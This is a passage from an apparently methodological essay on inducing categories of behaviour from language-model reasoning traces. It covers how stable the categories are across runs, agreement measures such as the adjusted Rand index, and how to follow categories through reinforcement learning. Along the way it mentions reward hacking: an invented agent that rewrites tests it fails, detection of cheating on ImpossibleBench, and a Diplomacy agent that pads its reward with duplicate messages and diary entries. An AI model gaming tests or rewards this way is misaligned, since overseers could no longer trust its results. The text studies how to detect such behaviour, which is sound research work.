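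### What can change between runs

One source of variation is the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. It can affect the annotator's wording, the starting centres in k-means and the layout of a t-SNE map. Hierarchical clustering needs no random start, but CoT Encyclopedia applies it to criteria that GPT-4o wrote, and those criteria can vary between runs.

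Researchers can fix the random seed, but this only repeats one arbitrary draw, and with a commercial model even that may not give identical results. *TopicGPT* (2023), which describes an early method for finding topics in documents with a language model, reports slightly different outputs from two runs with identical settings. It gives two possible reasons: the method adds some randomness when it corrects its own topic assignments, and the provider's model does not always give the same answer to the same input.

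The categories also depend on which traces are sampled, since a rare behaviour may occur in one sample and not in another. The order of the traces matters too. LOT starts from a single pair of traces and then adds only what is missing from its list, so the first few traces may influence how it divides up the later ones.

The other sources of variation are the researchers' choices of annotator model, prompt, embedding model and number of clusters. Repeating a run with new seeds does not test the effect of these choices. Ten runs with the same annotator and prompt could agree closely because they share the same bias, and a different annotator might produce a different list just as consistently.

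### Themes, definitions and assignments

Two runs can agree on themes (the general behaviours they find), on definitions (where one category ends and the next begins) or on assignments (which segments they group together). Agreement on themes is the easiest to reach and the least informative.

*Thematic Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to find themes in Italian material at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. Most themes overlapped. But at 0.5, the model had one theme for access to materials and sharing them, and another for their preservation and format. At 0.75, one theme combined preservation with accessibility. Someone comparing the lists loosely would find access and preservation in both, and could miss that the boundary between them had moved.

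The following invented case puts numbers on the difference. A pipeline groups the same ten segments twice:

| Segments | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Plans the next step | Plans the next step |
| 5–7 | Repeats a calculation | Checks a result |
| 8–10 | Checks a result by another method | Checks a result |

Both runs found planning and checking, so they agree completely on themes. For a stricter comparison, an analyst can use Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

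$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the items are groups, and two groups match only when they contain exactly the same segments, the runs share one group (segments 1–4) out of four distinct groups, so the overlap is 1/4.

The Rand index compares pairs of segments instead of whole groups. Ten segments make 45 pairs, and the two runs agree on a pair if both put it together or both keep it apart:

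| | Together in run 2 | Apart in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together in run 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Apart in run 1 | 9 | 24 |

They agree on 12 + 24 = 36 pairs, so the Rand index is 36/45 = 0.80. They disagree on the nine pairs that combine one of segments 5–7 with one of segments 8–10.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting the pairs that are together in both runs and comparing the count with what random assignment to groups of the same sizes would give. Run 1 puts 12 pairs together and run 2 puts 21 together, so chance alone would give 12 × 21 / 45 = 5.6 shared pairs. The index takes the average of 12 and 21, which is 16.5, as the highest possible value:

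$$\text{ARI} = \frac{12 - 5.6}{16.5 - 5.6} \approx 0.59$$

A value of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The three figures differ because they count different things as agreement. Jaccard overlap counts only exact matches, so a group that gained a single segment would count as entirely new. The Rand index also counts every pair of segments that both runs keep apart. With many small categories, most pairs are apart in any grouping, so even unrelated groupings look similar. The adjusted index corrects for this but still penalises run 2 for merging two groups, even though that run never separated segments that run 1 had put together.

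Two runs can also produce the same category names but assign segments to them differently. Suppose two runs on the same ten segments return the categories "plans" and "checks". The first assigns segments 1–5 to "plans" and the rest to "checks", while the second assigns segments 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 to "plans" and the rest to "checks". The names have a Jaccard overlap of 1, but the adjusted Rand index for the assignments is about −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

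### Whether the same themes return

Chen and colleagues tested LOT by running it five times with different seeds. Each run learned to tell DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from Phi-4-reasoning-plus by their traces on the CRUXEval programming questions. The five runs produced 93 features. Chen and colleagues embedded the name and definition of each feature, clustered the embeddings with DBSCAN, and named the 17 resulting clusters by hand. These clusters are the themes:

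| Runs in which the theme appeared | Number of themes |
|---|---|
| Four or five | 11 |
| Three | 3 |
| Two | 2 |
| One | 1 |

They conclude that the runs cover almost the same themes, which slightly overstates the overlap. By these counts, an average run contained 12 to 14 of the 17 themes, and the Jaccard overlap between two runs was roughly 0.5 to 0.8. A researcher who ran LOT only once would therefore have missed three to five themes that other runs found.

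The lists became more alike as the runs went on. During the first five updates, many features had appeared in only one or two runs, but after the sixth, most had appeared in four. The seed therefore seems to affect the order in which LOT finds behaviours more than whether it eventually finds them. LOT normally stops after 20 consecutive iterations without a change to the list, or when it reaches a limit on the number of training samples. Stopping sooner would save compute but make the list depend more on the seed.

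Accuracy at identifying the model averaged 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The five lists were therefore about equally useful for this task, though they may have contained different features. The task was also easy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus checks its answer's format unusually often on these questions, which probably gave every run one obvious difference to find. Seeds might matter more for two closely related models, such as AceReason and its predecessor, which LOT distinguished with only 65% accuracy on MATH-500.

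The themes are also broader than the features. The counts in the table allow at most 69 run-theme pairs, but there were 93 features. Unless DBSCAN left out many features as noise, some runs must have had two or more within one theme. One run may have divided checking into several categories where another had only one, as in the invented case. The number of themes also depends on DBSCAN's radius. A larger radius would merge more features and make the runs look more alike.

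All five runs used the same annotator, Llama-3.3, and prompts with the same four example behaviours. The examples may have made the categories more similar across runs by giving each run the same starting points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the annotator is underexplored. They tested only one pair of models on one set of questions, and they did not check whether the same segments received the same label in each run.

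Research on interviews suggests that how stable themes appear can depend heavily on the measure used. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports a test in which three language models each analysed one transcript about ketamine art therapy six times, with a different seed for each run. Cohen's kappa between runs averaged 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.842 for Claude. Claude's values also varied more, with a range of 0.396 compared with 0.232 for Gemini.

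Despite those high values, Gemini's six consensus themes had a consistency of only 50–83%, meaning that each appeared in three to five of the six runs. A reader who saw only the kappa would probably expect the same themes every time. The test used a single transcript, so it can't show whether other interviews would give similar figures.

### Whether the same segments fall together

Research on topic models, which group documents by subject, has focused more on assignments. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72 between runs of standard implementations on the same documents. That is higher than the 0.59 in the invented case, but far from the 1 that identical groupings would score. *TriTopic* proposes a rival method, so its developers had a reason to emphasise the weakness of existing ones. Strategies in reasoning traces may be harder to group consistently than subjects,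 because two documents about tax share more vocabulary than two passages that check an answer in different ways.

A language model may group documents more consistently than an older statistical method. *TopicGPT* compares the topics its method assigns to a collection of bills under default settings with those it assigns under several modified settings. The baseline was ten runs of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) with 79 topics. LDA finds topics from the words that tend to occur together. TopicGPT's assignments were more stable than LDA's by the adjusted Rand index and one other measure, and about equally stable by a third.

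This is encouraging for the use of annotator models, with two reservations. The language models of 2023 are long out of date, and TopicGPT's prompt includes a few example topics, which may help keep its lists similar across runs. Zhong and colleagues' test of cheating detection suggests that examples can also narrow what a model detects.

*Position* (2025), a paper about analysing clinical transcripts with language models, recommends testing stability by repeating parts of the pipeline with new seeds or bootstrap samples (random samples drawn from the data with replacement). Researchers would then compare the assignments using the adjusted Rand index or a similar measure. The paper notes that themes from two lists rarely match one to one, because one theme in the first list may correspond to several in the second. Comparing assignments avoids having to decide which names mean the same thing.

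LOT would suit such a test because its frequency encoding gives each sentence at most one label. Chen and colleagues' five lists could each label the same unseen sentences, and the adjusted Rand index could then compare the labels from every pair of lists. Sentences that a list does not cover would need separate treatment, since putting them in one group would count unrelated sentences as similar.

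As in the paraphrase test, the researchers would also need to label the sentences twice with the same list. Suppose the index is 0.80 for two labellings with the same list and 0.50 for labellings with different lists. The annotator's inconsistency would then account for some of the disagreement, and a better list would not remove that part. If both figures were about 0.50, changing the list would have added almost nothing to the disagreement, even if the lists looked different.

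### Resampling, cluster size and retraining

Zhong and colleagues ran Hodoscope ten times, varying the data rather than the annotator. Each run used a new random half of the actions and a new t-SNE map, but the same summaries and embeddings.

For comparison, they tried to find the same misbehaviour with HDBSCAN. They clustered the other groups' actions and ranked those of the group under study by how poorly they fitted these clusters. HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, so they tried powers of two and kept the size that worked best on each test. The table gives the average number of actions and the standard deviation over the ten runs:

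| Test | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Best minimum cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 4 ± 4 | 128 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 ± 1 | 20 ± 24 | 256 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | 3 ± 1 | 87 ± 45 | 2 |

Hodoscope's results barely changed when the sample or the map changed. However, the runs were not fully independent, because two random halves of a collection share about half of their actions. The test also did not vary the summaries, although switching to weaker models had made little difference. The ten runs show that the software keeps directing attention to the same behaviour, but not that different reviewers would divide the map into the same categories, since Hodoscope leaves the naming to them.

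The best cluster-size setting for HDBSCAN was 64 times as large for Commit0 as for IQuest-Coder-V1. Collections of different sizes may well need different settings, but Zhong and colleagues could find the best one only because they already knew which actions were misbehaviour. A researcher looking for unknown categories doesn't have that information. Even with the best setting, HDBSCAN did worse on the IQuest-Coder-V1 test than opening actions at random, which took 29 actions on average.

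These figures measure how quickly a search succeeds, so they don't show how much the clusters changed. Anyone who uses HDBSCAN to induce categories could check this by repeating the clustering at several minimum cluster sizes and noting which categories reappear. A category that appears at only one size deserves less confidence than one that appears at most sizes.

Methods that cluster activations also have a random element, because training an autoencoder starts from random weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports a test in which researchers trained a 15-direction autoencoder for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B five times with different seeds. For every two runs, they paired the directions one to one to maximise similarity, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average 93.3% of directions matched, compared with the roughly 30%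 that Paulo and Belrose had found for large autoencoders.

The researchers conclude that the categories come mainly from the structure of the activations and not from the seed. The result is good evidence that a small autoencoder is more consistent across runs than a large one, but the threshold makes the exact figure hard to interpret. A match at 0.7 means little if different directions from the same autoencoder are also very similar, and the study's first version reported similarities close to 1 between such directions. Counting how many mismatched pairs pass the threshold would show whether a match is meaningful.

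The comparison also stops before the naming step. The annotator could give two nearly identical directions different names if it saw different example sentences or worded its answer differently. All five runs used the same traces, so a collection with more law and less mathematics might produce different directions.

### Lists from different material

Cemri and colleagues found low Jaccard overlap between AdaMAST's lists for six subject areas (0.14 for codes, 0.50 for broad families of failure). Those lists came from different agents doing different tasks, whereas LOT's five runs all used the same two models and the same set of questions. So the low overlap doesn't show that AdaMAST would give less consistent categories than LOT if its runs were repeated.

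Much of the difference between the lists must come from the material. A code for breaking a physical law makes sense for science questions but not for a simulated marketplace, whose list instead had a code for failing to use bargaining power. Three of the six lists had no role-specific codes because the systems behind them had no distinct roles. If the pipeline had returned the same list for all six, it would have missed what was specific to each.

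Differences in list length also lower the overlap. The list for theorem questions had 13 codes and the list for command-line tasks had 44, so their overlap could be at most 13/44, or about 0.30. The system-level codes alone overlapped more, at 0.47 on average, but this also varied widely, from identical codes for science questions and the marketplace to none in common for competitive programming and a reading benchmark.

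Still, Cemri and colleagues do not report how much repeated inductions for one subject overlap, so the average of 0.14 can't show how much of the difference comes from the subject. If two inductions from the same traces overlapped by 0.80, the subject would account for most of the drop to 0.14, but if they overlapped by only 0.20, it would account for very little.

For theorem questions, AdaMAST produced 13 codes from 5 traces, 17 from 10, 16 from 20 and 21 from 40. In a separate set of runs, three seeds each gave 14 or 15 codes. Similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show that the codes were the same. The four trace samples also differed in size, so they are not repeats of one run.

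These comparisons of whole lists may understate how stable the common codes are. In the lists that Cemri and colleagues examined, the most frequent fifth of the codes covered about 60–80% of the failures, but Jaccard overlap gives a code that applies once the same weight as one that applies a hundred times. Two runs could therefore agree on most failures while disagreeing about many rare codes, so an analyst should report both the overlap of the lists and the agreement on labelled failures. Disagreement about rare codes may not matter much to a team that wants to count the main failures, but it matters to a team that induces a list in order to find unusual behaviour.

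### Whether there is a true list to find

Cemri and colleagues have a more fundamental reply to worries about stability, which is that there is no hidden true taxonomy to recover. They say that AdaMAST "induces" a taxonomy, and avoid the word "infers" because it would suggest that there is one. Grounded theorists of Charmaz's school would probably agree, since they hold that researchers construct categories.

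The reply is convincing for many disagreements. In the invented case, one run separates repeating a calculation from checking it by another method and the other run does not, but neither list is wrong. The finer list is better for studying whether checks catch mistakes, because a repeated calculation may contain the same mistake. The broader list is enough for comparing how often two models check anything.

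But the reply doesn't make instability harmless. If model A verifies more than model B under one list and less under another, readers need to know, whether or not either list is true. Using one frozen list throughout a study makes its counts comparable, which is essential for following a model across checkpoints, but the conclusion may still depend on which list the researchers froze. AdaMAST's agreement gate does not address this, because it tests whether annotators apply a finished list consistently, not whether a second induction would produce the same list. A safer approach is to repeat the analysis with several induced lists and give most weight to the conclusions that hold for all of them.

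Proponents of this reply must also accept that, if no list is the true one, a category's return in every run doesn't prove that it is a natural division in the model's behaviour. The category may return because of a bias in the annotator or the prompt. Even a plainly unsuitable list can be stable. A pipeline that puts every segment in one category gives the same result every time, and so does one that always groups security traces by SQL queries and redirects when the researcher wanted to study strategy.

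*Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) similarly criticises the common practice of treating repeated LDA outputs as evidence that the model has recovered the real topics. It proposes a measure that combines consistency between runs with accuracy on simulated data, for which the true topics are known.

Researchers could do the same with traces by writing or editing a collection to contain, say, eight behaviours at known frequencies, with subject and wording varied independently of behaviour. They could then run a pipeline several times and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the runs with each other and with the known grouping. If the runs matched each other closely but matched the known grouping poorly, the pipeline would be repeating a mistake, such as clustering by subject.

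Success on such traces would not guarantee success on real ones, which are longer and contain overlapping behaviours. The known grouping would also reflect how finely its designers chose to divide behaviour, so a pipeline that merged two of the eight groups would not necessarily be wrong. Even if real traces have no single true taxonomy, a label can still be factually wrong. For example, anyone can check the log to see whether an agent changed a test after it failed, and the answer does not depend on which list of categories the researcher uses.

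## Following induced categories through reinforcement learning

To find out what training changed, a researcher labels traces from several checkpoints and compares the counts. The comparison needs a single list of categories, but the behaviour changes during training. An induced list has to come from traces of a particular stage, and each choice of stage distorts the comparison differently.

### When to derive the list

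A fixed list derived from the first checkpoint gives counts that are comparable across checkpoints, but it lacks categories for behaviour that appears later. If an agent learns halfway through training to rewrite tests that it fails, an annotator using the early list would probably label these steps as ordinary edits, and the only sign of the new habit would be a slightly higher count for editing. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can impose a "stale lens" on new data.

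A list derived from the last checkpoint would include a category for rewriting tests. But an annotator may also apply that category to an early trace in which the agent corrected a faulty test, which would make the habit seem to have been there from the start. The list would also lack categories for behaviour that training removed.

Deriving a new list at every checkpoint avoids both problems but breaks the counts. In this invented case, the model behaves in exactly the same way at two checkpoints, and the researcher labels 100 segments from each:

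| Category | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a result | 30 | 18 |
| Checks a result by another method | – | 12 |
| All other categories | 70 | 70 |

The second list splits the old category of 30 segments into 18 and 12. A chart of "checks a result" would show a 40% fall, although the model checks as often as before. The error can also hide a real change. If checking rose to 45 segments at a third checkpoint and split in the same proportions, into 27 and 18, the chart would show a fall from 30 to 27 although checking had increased by half.

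Adding the counts for the two new categories restores the old category's count, but only if the researcher knows that both came from it. The adjusted Rand index and similar measures can show that two category lists divide the same segments differently, but not which trend to believe.

### Learning to play Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-235B-A22B through 25 steps of training on the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory, and in the "full-press" version they also negotiate by message, so they can form alliances and betray them. The model had ten tools, including ones for listing legal orders, sending messages, submitting moves and keeping a diary.

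The reward depended on messages and tool calls as well as the outcome. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it won and lost 1 for each it lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for every message sent during the movement phases and lost 0.1 for a malformed tool call. Each training step used 128 games. Two runs, one in which the model improved and one in which it stalled, produced 6,400 game records in total.

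Most of the analysis used 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each step. Yan and colleagues pooled the games from all steps, then looked for behaviours in two ways. Because they pooled the games first, the same hypotheses about behaviour cover the whole run.

The first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. The researchers ran the game records through Gemma 3 27B, rather than the model they were training, and used a ready-made autoencoder with about 262,000 features as a set of tags for the text. For each feature, they measured how closely its activity in the agent's output correlated with the training step. A language model then described the most strongly correlated features and rated how interesting they were. The researchers dropped those with low ratings and had a language model group similar features into what they call Meta-Features.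 One of these combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles.

The second method used summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined the summaries for each step into one. Claude Opus 4.5 used these to propose hypotheses about what changed during training. The hypotheses tended to describe patterns across whole games, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, whereas the features captured local habits such as issuing ultimatums.

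The autoencoder avoids part of the dilemma. Its features existed before the training run, and the traces only determine which of them to report, so their activity can be compared from step to step. But the correlations measure a steady rise or fall. A behaviour that appeared at step 8 and vanished after step 18 would have a correlation near zero and would probably not be reported.

### Which hypotheses held up

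Yan and colleagues tested whether each hypothesis helped a language-model judge tell early play from late play. The judge saw two 250-token passages, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and had to identify which came later. It answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. Three models served as judges.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed, to decide whether a hypothesis had helped. Suppose 12 answers change, 10 from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. If the hypothesis made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, just below the usual 5% threshold.

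They also asked people. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each had come from, and 32 volunteers did the early-or-late task themselves with 18 hypotheses:

| Source of the hypotheses | Developers found helpful | Developers found clear | Significantly helped the model judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
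| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The hypotheses from summaries got the best ratings but did worst in both practical tests. This suggests that evaluations that ask only whether an analysis seems reasonable, like the one Lee and colleagues ran for CoT Encyclopedia, can be misleading. However, the task was unfair to hypotheses about whole games. For example, nobody can tell from 250 tokens whether the agent became less likely to be eliminated early.

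The grouped features did best with the model judges. The most useful hypotheses, about self-correction in mid-thought and the Napoleonic persona, raised accuracy by 53 and 47 points. But the researchers made the task easier by choosing one passage because it showed the behaviour and the other at random. If a judge is given the hypothesis that royal titles become more common, and only one passage contains them, it will choose that passage as the later one. It would be right even if royal titles were equally common throughout training, so the test mainly shows that the behaviour is easy to recognise.

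When the researchers chose both passages at random, the average gain for hypotheses from features was 7 points instead of 8, so the selection doesn't explain the average gain. That gain is far smaller than the best results, though. The researchers don't separately report how many hypotheses were significant in this fairer version. They also treated the three judges' answers as independent, although all three read the same pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

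For the volunteers, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several passages contained no foreign language. These figures are very uncertain because the 277 responses include the questions without a hypothesis, leaving perhaps eight for each hypothesis. The researchers say they compared answers on the same pairs, but they seem to have used one overall baseline, since every published gain equals the accuracy with the hypothesis minus 48%. A hypothesis that happened to be tested on easy pairs would then look helpful.

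Yan and colleagues also put ten of the hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as significant ($p = 0.006$). They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, but their test statistic fits twenty of each. With ten of each, the same averages and spreads would give a $p$ slightly over 0.05. They also didn't compare the hypotheses with other advice of similar length, so any sensible advice about Diplomacy might have helped.

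### Repeated diary entries and an unused tool

Two findings from the game records are more convincing because a keyword search of the logs confirmed them. One feature tracked when the agent sent duplicate messages, an unsurprising habit since each message earned 0.02 points. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They interpret the diary entries as reward-seeking behaviour that had spread to a similar action, though the model may have become more repetitive in general.

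A fixed list based on the reward rules would probably have included repeated messages but not repeated diary entries. People found the diary entries by looking where the feature pointed.

The other finding was that a classifier using 20 features could tell the two runs' games apart fairly well from step 6, although their rewards were similar until step 9. Most of the difference came from one feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game, which only the successful run learned to do. One run of each kind isn't enough to establish a general warning sign. A count of successful calls to the tool would probably have shown the same difference, but someone would first have had to think of counting them.

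The study comes close to deriving a list of behaviours from outcome-based reinforcement learning with tools, but its reward function also rewarded messages and penalised malformed calls. *ToRL* and *ReTool* tracked models as they learned to use code, but used measures chosen by researchers. *CoT Encyclopedia*'s training experiments rewarded only correct answers, but the models had no tools and the categories came from other models. None of these four studies combines an outcome-only reward, tools and a list derived from the traces of the training run.

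### Answer format and subject

Lee and colleagues studied which properties of the training questions affect how a model reasons. They trained 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They left out the usual reward for formatting because a model can receive it for a wrong answer.

CoT Encyclopedia tested the effect of answer format by training one model on open-ended mathematics problems and another on the same problems with five answer options. It tested the effect of subject by comparing mathematics with science and common-sense questions, all in multiple-choice form because a correct open-ended answer to a science question can take many forms, which makes it hard for a program to grade. GPT-4o then labelled the trained models' responses on the paper's six dimensions.

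Format had by far the larger effect. On MATH-500, 84.1% of the responses from the model trained on multiple choice counted as bottom-up, compared with 13.1% for the model trained on open-ended problems. Lee and colleagues give this difference as a Cohen's d of 1.58. The figure actually matches a related measure for proportions, Cohen's h:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.841} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.131} \approx 1.58$$

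The arcsine gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, where proportions vary less from sample to sample. The ordinary formula for d would give about 2.0. Both values are well above 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. The effect of format was weaker on the other benchmarks, at 1.03 on MMLU-Redux and 0.51 on GPQA-Diamond.

They say that the effect of subject was always below 0.2. Their table contains two higher values, 0.37 and 0.44, but these repeat figures from a comparison of two other models and don't fit the percentages beside them. Recalculating from the percentages gives no effect above about 0.14, so the claim seems right. But it covers only multiple-choice training, and subject might matter more for open-ended questions.

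Format probably changed the models' strategy. A model with five options can eliminate the implausible ones instead of working out the answer, and a random guess earns the reward one time in five. The difference was also largest on MATH-500, whose questions have no options, so the models must have carried their strategies over from training.

But some of the difference is clearly in writing style. The model trained on open-ended problems was wordier and wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the model trained on multiple choice. GPT-4o may have mistaken some of this for a difference in method. The labels are also hard to reconcile with a single change of strategy. On MATH-500, the model trained on multiple choice was labelled deductive much more often than the other (81.9% against 14.1%), but on MMLU-Redux it was labelled deductive much less often (27.5% against 76.8%).

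Based on responses to another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Lee and colleagues liken multiple-choice training to breadth-first search, in which a model considers several paths early on. On the three benchmarks with published percentages, GPT-4o chose "parallel" over "sequential" more often for the model trained on open-ended problems, the opposite of what the comparison suggests. The training probably did change how the models solve problems, but these six dimensions don't reliably show what changed.

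The list of categories may be part of the problem. It came from three larger models that had not had this training, and it has no category for eliminating options, the strategy that multiple-choice training seems most likely to teach. A list fixed early can miss behaviours that later training introduces. The experiment also compares only finished models, so it can't show when the differences appeared. A better test would give both models the same problems with and without options, and label the responses with a list derived from those responses.

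### A list that changes with the system

AdaMAST takes the opposite approach and revises its list of categories as the system changes, which Cemri and colleagues call online refinement. They tested it during a search over agent programs, not during reinforcement learning. The search repeatedly rewrote a program's prompts, roles and order of work without changing the underlying model's weights. The test can therefore show how a revisable list behaves, but not how training changes a model.

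The pipeline revises its list of codes when the score has barely improved over ten iterations of the search. It applies the current list to recent traces and proposes codes to merge, add or relabel. In the longest run, 97 iterations on olympiad mathematics, this happened at iterations 29, 78 and 92.

By iteration 92, the annotator no longer recorded 12 of the 28 failure codes on the mid-run list. The severity-weighted total had fallen by 23%, although the number of failures recorded per iteration was about the same. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the search had eliminated some kinds of failure and left harder ones.

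The list also shrank from 36 codes to 16. A code may therefore have stopped appearing because a revision merged or dropped it, not because the agents stopped making the mistake. Merging codes in this way is the reverse of the invented case. The same problem affects the share of role-specific failures, which rose from 39.8% to 46.9%. The researchers attribute the rise to programs with more roles, but role-specific codes made up 6 of the original 36 and 5 of the final 16, so part of the rise could come from cutting the other codes.

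They avoided this problem in a separate comparison by applying the final list to four finished programs, each tested on the same 655 problems. Violating the output format was the main failure in 16 cases for the original program and in none for the one developed with AdaMAST. The AdaMAST program had 8 failures in which its checker gave a wrong final answer, and the other three had none. Because the list was the same for all four, this is better evidence that the kinds of failure changed. But the list came from the AdaMAST search, so it may describe that program's failures better than the others'.

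### Keeping the counts comparable

Pooling traces from all checkpoints before deriving the list gives early and late behaviour the same chance of getting a category, but it works less well for behaviour that appears near the end. If a new behaviour appears only at the last of 25 checkpoints, in 10% of segments, it makes up 0.4% of an evenly pooled collection, and clustering could easily miss it. Taking extra traces from late checkpoints while building the list would help, as long as the final counts use equal samples from each checkpoint. Pooling also has to wait until training is over, so it can't help anyone decide whether to stop a run that is going badly.

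The list can change during training if all the traces are relabelled after each revision. Taxi keeps each published taxonomy as a fixed version, reassigns every step in the project when there is a new version, and leaves the old versions available. In the invented case, applying the second list to the first checkpoint would also give about 18 and 12, so the apparent fall would disappear. Comparing the old and new labels of the same segments would show where the 12 had come from.

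Relabelling is expensive if a language model assigns the labels, and it doesn't prevent an annotator from reading late categories into early traces. Shuffling the traces and hiding their checkpoint numbers would reduce that risk. People could also check a sample of the early segments that received a late category.

A residual category for segments that fit nothing on the list can show when the list needs revising. If it grows from 4% of segments to 15% during training, the model is probably doing something the list doesn't cover, and reading those segments may reveal what it is. This works only if the assignment method can leave a segment unlabelled. Taxi's patterns and definitions allow this, but its embedding clusters don't. Even when the method allows it, an annotator may put a new behaviour under an old category.

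The three remedies work best together. During training, a team could use a frozen list with a residual category, and revise the list and relabel everything when that category grows. After training, it could derive another list from the pooled traces and see whether the main trends remain. Some counts don't depend on the list, such as how often an agent ends a phase correctly, repeats a diary entry or edits a test just after failing it. The team could track a few of these throughout the run and compare them with any trend in the induced categories.
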